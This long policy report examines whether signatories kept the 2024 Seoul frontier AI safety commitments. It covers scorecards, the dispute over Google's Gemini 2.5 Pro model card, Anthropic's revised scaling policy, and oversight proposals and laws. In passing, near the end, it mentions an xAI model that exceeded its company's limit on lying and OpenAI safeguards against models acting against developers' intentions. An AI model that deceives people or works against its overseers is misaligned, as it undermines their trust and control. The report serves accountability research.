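SaferAI took its criteria from risk management, not from the Seoul text, so its scores do not measure how fully companies kept their Seoul commitments. Signatories lose marks for not appointing an executive risk officer or not having their board oversee a risk committee, though they never promised to do either. Anthropic's 34% is a judgement of whether its framework describes good risk management, which is a harder test than whether it contains what the company promised.

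### What scorecards cannot establish

SaferAI checked whether companies describe the right processes, not how good those processes are, so a high score would not show that a framework works. A company could earn marks for clear thresholds that are far too high, or for promising an outside audit and then hiring an auditor without the necessary expertise. A grader would need internal documents and test results to find such faults.

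Low scores are somewhat more informative. SaferAI based its criteria on practices it thinks companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. The company may still do more than it writes down. Detailed promises can expose it to legal liability, so it may have a reason to keep the public version vague.

None of the scorecards measure whether a company follows its framework. Fernhill, the hypothetical company with a twelve-page framework, would get the same score from SaferAI whether its staff ran every promised test or none. If it replaced its single sentence on cyberattacks with a detailed plan, its score would rise before anyone at the company did anything differently. SaferAI acknowledges that this could reward companies for making strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

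The AI Safety Index comes a little closer to assessing what companies actually do. Its reviewers saw model cards, survey answers, press investigations and records of how companies had treated whistleblowers. But the Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot independently verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It did not try to grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also has difficulty distinguishing a company that hides good work from one that does bad work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

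Better access would solve only part of the problem. A few companies promise outside reviews of their own compliance, but a reviewer can only check commitments that are specific enough to test. Meta's framework, for example, refers to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate," so even a reviewer with every test result and every email from Meta's safety staff would have to decide what the company meant. SaferAI concludes that the current frameworks may do more to help companies develop their own practices than to help outsiders hold them to account.

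## What happened when a signatory was accused of breaking its commitments?

Two accusations drew wide attention, and nobody with authority over the commitments appears to have ruled on either. In 2025, campaigners and 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released without a model card. Google denied it, and the British government answered questions on the subject without giving a view. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Critics said it had broken its commitments, and Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped the pledge.

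### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, the activist group behind the later complaint, describes the model as arguably the most capable any company had released. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly a frontier model, so the Seoul commitments applied.

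The missing card became news on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised similar reports to the White House in 2023, under the G7's Hiroshima code, and at Seoul. Google then released the documents piecemeal, and the last important fact emerged in August, when the company answered questions from TIME magazine.

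| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no model card |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says the card is missing because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
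| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers but names none |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | PauseAI's letter appears, and TIME reports that the British AI Security Institute got the model only after its release |

The "experimental" label was a weak excuse. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, said Google used experimental releases to try out a model in a limited way and would publish the model card at the production launch. But according to TIME, Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

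The delay also meant that the model had been public for 34 days before Google reported, in its document of 28 April, "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

### The letter from parliamentarians

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and a "troubling breach of trust". It asked the company to define deployment to include any publicly accessible model, set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and disclose which outside bodies tested each released model and when.

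News reports said 60 people had signed the letter, and its web page now lists 63. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. Only 14 sit in the House of Commons. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which had no part in the Seoul summit. The protest was broad, but it had less weight than a parliamentary committee with the power to call witnesses.

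Google replied that it was keeping its promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the British institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In the statements that TIME and Fortune quoted, Google did not agree to any of the three demands.

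### The accusation and the text

The complaint rests on four passages of the commitments, some of which are stronger evidence against Google than others. In the best-practice list, as AGORA reproduces it, signatories agree to "publicly report model or system capabilities", limitations and suitable uses. TIME and Fortune wrote that the same promise covered risk assessments, but those come under paragraph VII. The promise sets no deadline, so a model card published after 22 days satisfies its wording. Supporters of the letter could fairly answer that most people would take a promise to report on a model to mean reporting when the public gets it, and that Google could have asked for a grace period if it had wanted one.

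Paragraph I commits companies to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model or system" and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it ran tests before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. Google gave the British institute the model only after release, which was a poor way to treat a body set up to test advanced models, but the commitments do not guarantee any institute earlier access. PauseAI claims only that Google violated "the spirit" of this paragraph. Some of the letter's supporters inferred from the late model card that the tests before release could not have been thorough. They may be right, but the card could also have been late because writing up results takes time.

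In Paragraph VII, signatories promise "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier paragraphs, except where information is dangerous or commercially sensitive. It also sets no deadline, and the April and June documents probably satisfied it. The exceptions are unlikely to have covered the testers' names, since Google gave several of them to a magazine in August. Nolan and Kahn also asked whether the American AI safety institute, part of Google's home government, had evaluated the model, but neither Fortune nor TIME reports an answer.

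The case against Google is strongest on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google did not mention outsiders in the first card and did not name them in the second document. It ignored Fortune's direct questions about government testing. PauseAI found no names in the technical reports published up to June. Google could argue that paragraph VIII requires only a general description of its process, not one for each model. But "third-party external testers" does not describe a process, and it leaves open whether any government was involved. On the ordinary meaning of the text, Google failed to keep this promise for five months, then largely kept it by emailing a journalist.

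The document defines frontier AI and home governments but not deployment, so an adjudicator would also have had to decide what "deploying" means. Without an adjudicator, Google could treat a release to the whole public as a trial, and PauseAI could only object.

### A real breach, but how serious?

Some commentators on AI safety accepted that Google had not fully complied but thought the breach was minor. They pointed out that Google was still among the better companies at publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. They thought most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally, so a public launch is an odd time to require a report. They also worried that a strict launch-day deadline would lead staff to rush their evaluations, and one preferred a deadline one month after release. Google's first model card would have met that deadline, but the fuller document would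 have missed it by a few days.

The comparison with other companies is accurate. OpenAI published its report on deep research 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies but had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

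Google's breach is still serious, even though these examples make it look less unusual. If several signatories publish late without consequences, the others will reasonably conclude that the timing is optional. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune that companies unable to fulfil "even their most basic" commitments were releasing models too quickly.

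### The British government's answers

On 24 June 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. In a written answer on 2 July, *Google* (Clark, 2025), the minister Feryal Clark gave what became her standard reply, that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework for its attention to deceptive AI models, and Google's plans to publish safety cases.

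A second question that same day was what assessment the secretary had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July Clark gave the same answer word for word, including a typing error ("ongoing discussions will all major developers"). She did not mention the model or say whether the government had made an assessment. In the UK Parliament record, her answer that day to the general question about all signatories is a shorter version of the same text.

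The AI Security Institute belongs to Clark's own department, so she could have asked her staff whether Google had given them the model, and when. MPs would then have had the answer seven weeks before TIME published it. There may have been a sensible reason for saying nothing, since the institute relies on companies to let it test their models and could have lost that access after a public rebuke. But when asked whether Google had kept its commitments, the government praised Google's framework.

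The questions were addressed to Peter Kyle, who had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. The answers came before the letter, so they do not show how ministers reacted to it.

### Google's later releases

Google's record since then is mixed. Gallagher describes a dispute from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the signatories in 2025. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

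In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, the company said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had also run further tests, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with a model card. Gallagher concludes that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

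If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred to the previous model's evaluations. That gap is shorter than the 22 days in 2025, and Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card on time. But there is no evidence that the letter caused the improvement, and the Deep Think release suggests that Google still decides for itself when a model counts as new.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

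The second case concerns the central promise of the Seoul commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the company's framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The next version no longer contained that commitment. It took effect on 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit closed.

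Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for the most dangerous models. If a model could help experts make new biological weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It recommends that the industry go much further and show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

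Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay its own model until its safeguards match theirs.

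Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. The first promise doesn't apply because the rival is too close, and the second doesn't apply because the rival is too careless, so neither obliges Anthropic to wait. Outsiders would most want a company to stop in a race like this.

In exchange, Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, including its reasons for going ahead with a model despite the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. About once a year, it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

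### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

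Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, which would persuade governments and competitors to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could put some of the strongest protections in place alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

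Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thought Anthropic might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, potentially for years. He also wrote that the policy had put staff under pressure to find that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding would have had such serious consequences. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

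Karnofsky works for Anthropic, which benefits commercially from not having to stop. But his account of the pressure on staff deserves particular weight because it reflects badly on a system he helped design. The other signatories also judge their own models, so they presumably face the same temptation.

### The new policy and paragraph IV

In paragraph IV, signatories promise, according to the UK government's summary, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. The paragraph makes no exception for what competitors do. Under its new policy, Anthropic could conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world and still go ahead, as long as it explained why and obtained the necessary approvals. On a plain reading, that is incompatible with paragraph IV.

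One possible defence is that the commitments allow a company to base its thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", so Anthropic could define intolerable risk by how much risk its model adds when other dangerous models already exist. But Anthropic has not set such a threshold. It promises to discuss this added risk in a report, without naming in advance a level at which it would stop.

The better defence is the clause that lets approaches "evolve in the future", provided the company publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic fully met that condition by releasing the new policy and a long explanation on the same day. One of the policy's designers also answered critics in detail. Few companies have explained a retreat so openly, although the announcement does not mention the Seoul commitments.

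It is less clear whether the clause covers a change this large, and the text supports either reading. The clause refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which suggests that everything in those paragraphs may change, including the promise to stop. On that reading Anthropic broke nothing, but any signatory could have dropped the promise in paragraph IV at any time by publishing a blog post. The clause also gives "the evolving state of the science" as the reason for flexibility. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is a scientific reason, but its points about competitors and slow governments are not. An adjudicator could therefore have accepted part of the explanation and rejected the rest.

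### Critics and defenders of the change

thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Gallagher sees the change as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules. She cites a July 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

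Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They point out that the old pledge had always been conditional. The first version, in force when Anthropic signed at Seoul, had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge to be binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

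Williams and Freund think that Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that it is better to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They note that the company has not lowered any of its existing protections. But they expect the change to make the release of a dangerous model more likely, because publishing a worrying report will not cause the scandal that breaking an explicit pledge would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

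No government or summit host appears to have ruled on whether the change was compatible with the Seoul commitments. The New Delhi summit had just ended, and the next one was about a year away. The change seems to have lasted, since the contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still lists the industry-wide recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

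### Disputes over xAI's and OpenAI's own rules

Gallagher describes two further disputes, in which companies were accused of breaking rules they had kept on paper. In August 2025, a week after setting its 50% limit on lying, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9% on the test used for that limit. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Outsiders could spot the problem immediately because xAI, unlike most signatories, had published both the limit and the test result.

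The other dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity capability, which under the framework should have triggered safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the passage. OpenAI had already released the model, and no independent body existed to settle the question.

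## Why did the summits leave the checking to outsiders?

The most likely reason is that the Seoul commitments didn't assign anyone to check, and no government volunteered. No host appears to have publicly explained why it didn't check, so every explanation involves some inference. Six are plausible, though some have much stronger evidence than others.

| Explanation | Evidence that the condition existed |
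|---|---|
| The commitments gave no one a mandate | The text of the commitments |
| The series has no permanent secretariat | Published studies of the series |
| France and India had not negotiated the text | Inference from who announced it |
| Both hosts wanted to discuss adoption, investment and development | Summit documents and statements by officials |
| The United States turned against international oversight | Statements by American officials |
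| Hosts had domestic companies to promote | Inference from speeches and business announcements |

Even where documents or officials confirm the condition, they do not give it as the reason for the lack of a review.

### Testing the explanations

Governments could have given someone a mandate to check the commitments, as they were doing for a similar code at the time. In line with a declaration of March 2024, two months before Seoul, the G7 asked the OECD for "appropriate mechanisms to monitor the voluntary application" of its Hiroshima code of conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Britain belongs to the G7, so its officials knew that a voluntary code could have a monitor. It is unclear why the Seoul text doesn't provide for one. Companies may have been more willing to sign without a monitor, or ministers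 may have thought that publishing the frameworks was enough.

The summits have no permanent secretariat, so a new host can easily lose track of what companies promised the previous one. The Global Network Initiative describes an "accountability deficit" in the absence of formal monitoring. But checking whether companies had published their frameworks would have taken one official a day or two, and the British institute already had people following the frameworks. Governments could also have given the commitments a chair and a secretariat, as they did for the International AI Safety Report, which survived two changes of host as a result.

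The fact that France and India had not negotiated the text is a weaker explanation, because Britain and South Korea had announced the commitments themselves and neither published a review. The text also named the summit in France as the deadline, which gave the French organisers almost nine months' notice. The explanation fits India better, since the deadline had passed a year before its summit.

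The hosts' own priorities were an obstacle to checking the commitments. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes the French event partly as an attempt to attract investment and make Europe a leading AI developer. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, which a senior official in its technology ministry called a deliberate effort to democratise the series. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the result "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

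Yet the French summit did have room for voluntary safety promises. The OECD launched its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code there, while the Seoul commitments shared a one-hour panel with the Hiroshima process, according to interface. Both sets of promises were voluntary and concerned the risks of advanced AI. The main difference was that the G7 had asked the OECD a year earlier to prepare a framework for the Hiroshima code. This is the best evidence that the lack of a similar mandate for the Seoul commitments mattered more than the summit's agenda.

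American opposition came too late to explain why the Paris summit didn't check the commitments. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the summit, when any serious review would already have been well under way. It could have stopped a late attempt, but there is no sign of one. American opposition better explains the lack of a check at New Delhi, where the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright. Even there, the US endorsed a declaration full of voluntary measures, which Brookings reads as a hint that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation. A list of the frameworks developers had published would have been non-binding too.

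France may have wanted to protect its only signatory, which had published nothing. Protecting domestic companies does not explain the choice in India or Britain, since no signatory has its headquarters in either country. India did want investment from foreign signatories, though, and Britain more probably kept silent to protect its institute's access to models.

### For and against outside checking

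Outsiders were much faster than any summit could have been. The Midas Project published its grades nine days after the deadline, and METR published its comparison the following month. A joint statement at a summit needs the agreement of dozens of governments, and any of them may object to a sentence about a company based in its country.

Outside groups were also free to name companies. They weren't hosting a summit or announcing investments, so they could ask whether Mistral had published a framework without offending their hosts. Officials could then use the results, as the ITU did in its governance report.

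The main weakness of relying on outside groups is that they can read what companies publish but cannot see test logs or the minutes of a safety committee, and companies have no duty to answer their questions. Four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute surveyed in 2026 did not reply. A home government would have been better placed to ask because, unlike a campaign group, it could have invoked the Seoul provision on sharing confidential detail, though that provision is weak.

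Outside checking is also hard to fund. The Global Network Initiative complains that the summits' hosts and topics are unpredictable, which makes it hard for civil society to plan and pay for long-term work. A tracker costs little to start but is tedious to maintain, and METR has already stopped naming the signatories that have no framework. If a group loses interest or runs out of money, nobody is obliged to take over its work.

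Graders also use different criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on one scorecard and a quarter as high on another, so each company can cite the result it prefers. Companies would have found it harder to dismiss a standard that their own governments had agreed on, although those governments might have chosen lenient criteria.

### The OECD's reporting framework

An official body, the OECD, was already collecting reports from some of the same companies. At the G7's request, it tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025, eleven months after the declaration. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how this Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire works.

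Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can submit a report to the OECD if it is based in an OECD country or certain partner countries. Each report answers 39 open questions in seven sections, which cover finding risks, security, reporting on what systems can do, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. The first four sections overlap with much of the Seoul text. The OECD accepts reports at any time and encourages organisations to update them every year.

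Under the first version of the form, a company could write as much or as little as it liked, about one model or the whole organisation. Microsoft submitted 60 pages and Anthropic 10, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14.

Only six of the twenty Seoul signatories appear to have filed a report. The table shows them, along with Mistral, which has promised one.

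| Signatory | Report published in 2025 | Report published on 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October, 23 pages | No, though it had pledged one |
| Anthropic | April, 10 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | None | Yes |
| Google | April, 28 pages | Probably |
| Microsoft | April, 60 pages | Yes |
| Mistral AI | None | No, though it had pledged one |
| OpenAI | April, 30 pages | Yes |

The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name, but says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. It also publishes summaries covering the participants as a group. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, for example, reports that "some organisations" use outside audits or expert panels to check their risk management. It does not name them there, so a reader would have to search the individual answers to find out whether OpenAI was one of them.

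The OECD does not grade these self-reports, and some participants want to keep it that way. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues recount that the idea met objections when the researchers interviewed eleven participating organisations and held a meeting to discuss the results. Some companies might stop reporting if the OECD began to grade their answers.

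A new version from May 2026 should at least make the reports easier to compare. It has a more structured form, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or only use them (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, pledged to complete it. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September, in time for its next analysis, which may explain why it published 31 of them on a single day in October.

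The OECD could have collected similar reports on the Seoul commitments. The task would have been smaller than the one it took on for the G7, with only twenty companies and eight paragraphs to cover. Starting from the list of signatories would also have solved a problem with the Hiroshima reports, which no company is required to file. Meta was only invited to file one, so its absence proves nothing. A missing report from Mistral would have been a finding, because Mistral had promised a framework at Seoul.

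The OECD would have been an awkward choice for the Chinese signatories, though. Dennis and colleagues note that China does not regard the G7 and the OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance. China is not an OECD member, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI might not qualify to report. The summit organisers would have had to send the form themselves or accept a gap in the results.

The Paris summit could therefore have checked whether each developer had published a framework and made a simple comparison of each framework with the Seoul text. Judging whether the frameworks would control the risks would have taken longer and caused more argument. Checking whether developers followed their frameworks would have been harder still, because no summit had the right to inspect a company.

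### Hiring someone to look inside

A company can give an outsider that access voluntarily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies hire an independent firm to check only whether they follow their own framework.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The four large accounting firms, KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte, have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Firms that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Consultants, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors also each lack something important. All three options they suggest include an accounting firm, working alone or, at greater cost, with a testing firm or several kinds of specialist. The paper has fourteen authors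 from several organisations, including METR, which might get some of this work.

The reviewer's access could range from published documents and board minutes to internal reports, staff interviews and test results. At Fernhill, the hypothetical company that reported in its model card only that its new model was below the biological threshold, the reviewer could use the organisation chart to confirm that the safety committee exists, and the committee's written procedures to find out what it had to do before a release. Staff could explain who ran the tests. The system logs would show when the tests were run. If that was two days after the release, the verdict on Fernhill's adherence would change from "unknown" to "fail".

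The reviewer first has to turn the framework into something checkable. The simplest method is to mark each promise as kept, partly kept or broken. A more thorough method is to divide each promise into specific controls, such as a meeting after every release, and test a random sample of them. Neither works well on a vague promise. In its 2025 framework, for example, Anthropic said it "may" ask outside experts for advice before a final decision, so it would have kept that promise whether or not it asked.

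Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition.

| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI testing firm | Accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Access | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and interviews with staff | Also test results, logs and technical systems |
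| The public sees | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Governments and major customers see | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company has broken its framework | No delay to any release | Delay until it fixes a few key problems | Delay until it fixes a wider set of key problems |
| Frequency | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

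They think leading companies could manage either of the first two versions now. The minimal version would do little for the public, since a company could announce that it had been reviewed and keep a bad result secret. The middle version would be a real advance because an outsider would learn whether a named company had followed its framework.

Homewood and colleagues do not estimate what a review would cost. The company would pay the reviewer's fees, which rise with the length of the work, and its managers, lawyers and technical staff would have to spend time on it. Some of this work is the same however small the company is, so a review would burden a small signatory like Magic much more than it would burden Google.

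Reviewers could also leak secrets. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Staff may withhold information if they fear for their jobs or the value of their shares. The company also chooses and pays its reviewer, who therefore has a reason to keep a large client happy. Accountants face the same conflict, and auditing has survived it despite scandals. The evidence that reviews make people follow the rules comes from other industries, so the effect of reviews on AI companies is still a guess.

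Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that two signatories, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it kept a yearly outside review of its procedures. It is unclear whether either company has published a review. Both were already among the companies with the more complete frameworks, and the signatories that most need checking are less likely to volunteer. A summit could ask all twenty signatories to commission a review and hand over the overall result. Companies could refuse, since they did not promise this at Seoul, but their refusals would be public.

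### Proposals for a standing body

Several groups want the summit series to track the promises made at its meetings. Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the series should concentrate on advanced AI, include companies and civil society, and plan its agenda closely with the AI safety institutes. That would have let the people best able to judge the commitments discuss them at the summits. Dennis and colleagues wanted a regular schedule and hosts chosen two summits ahead. They also suggested that a leading AI country co-host with another country, because a series run only by the countries with frontier companies would exclude most of the world.

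The most detailed plan comes from a group that Velasco led at the Oxford Martin School, with Yoshua Bengio among its co-authors. They propose a small core staff that would stay on between summits and work with people from each host. The main summit would remain annual, and ministers and technical experts would hold smaller meetings in between, partly to follow up on earlier commitments. One track of the series would deal with advanced AI and another with its wider benefits, so a host like India would not have to choose between them.

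The meetings in between would matter because companies often change their safety frameworks. Anthropic published four new versions of its framework in early 2026, all after the New Delhi summit had opened, and an annual stocktake would have missed three of them.

In July 2026, eighteen months after the original plan, its supporters were still asking for most of it. The Oxford Martin School acknowledged that the summit series had grown and had announced hosts up to 2028, but again called for two tracks, technical meetings and a more durable secretariat. Naming hosts in advance lets them plan together, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking the commitments made in Seoul in 2024.

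Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to rebuilding the series around safety. Writing for RUSI after the Paris summit, he warned that mixing extreme risks with economic growth and social harms would set supporters of each topic against one another and produce weak results on all of them. He thought the United States would more readily accept separate talks among technical and security experts, because those talks would cover only the most advanced models. The two-track plan partly addresses this objection, but both tracks would still have the same host, and it would decide which one got its attention.

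Torchio takes the opposite view and calls determined engagement in the summits the best hope for international coordination on AI safety. But she wrote that days after the Paris summit, before the New Delhi summit focused even less on safety.

Stronger demands could also drive participants away, a risk Dennis and colleagues raised before Paris. The Trump administration would probably see a secretariat with the power to judge companies as the kind of global governance it rejects. Companies could leave too, or decline to sign the next set of promises. These are good reasons to begin with a publication check, which requires nothing of companies beyond what they have already agreed to do.

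A shared record would be a very modest form of checking. A post on the OECD's AI website proposes a central platform for the decisions and action points of each summit, because the series has no permanent host institution. A page there on the Seoul commitments would need only to list the twenty companies, with links to their frameworks and the dates of publication. Each host could pass this record on to the next.

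## Have laws taken over the checking?

Laws have taken over part of the checking, mostly for the largest developers. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have all passed laws on the severe risks of advanced AI, and all but South Korea's use the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Nearly half the signatories probably fall outside all five laws, and Britain, which announced the commitments with South Korea, has no such law.

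The laws identify the most powerful models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Law | Developers with the full duties | What they publish or file | Who checks | Must they follow their own framework? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable from August 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁵ calculations, or models the Commission designates | Under the Code of Practice, a framework and model reports, filed with the AI Office | AI Office | Indirectly, through the Act's own duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
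| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | A public framework and model reports, and confidential summaries of internal risks | Attorney General, without routine inspections | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | Yes | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
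| Illinois's SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | As in California | Much as in California, plus an audit report | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General | Yes | Reportedly $3 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, from January 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁶ calculations | Results of their risk management, filed with the science ministry | Science ministry | No framework required | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

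### The European Union

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, points out that these duties are broadly worded, with little guidance on how to comply. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they are obeying the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The passage on thresholds, which METR reproduces, is stricter than the Seoul text because risk levels must be measurable and at least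 one must be higher than the model has reached. xAI's February 2025 draft would not have met these requirements because its thresholds were blank.

The Code also requires companies to use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. CSIS reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exceptions, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

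Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories had signed at least part of the Code by August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

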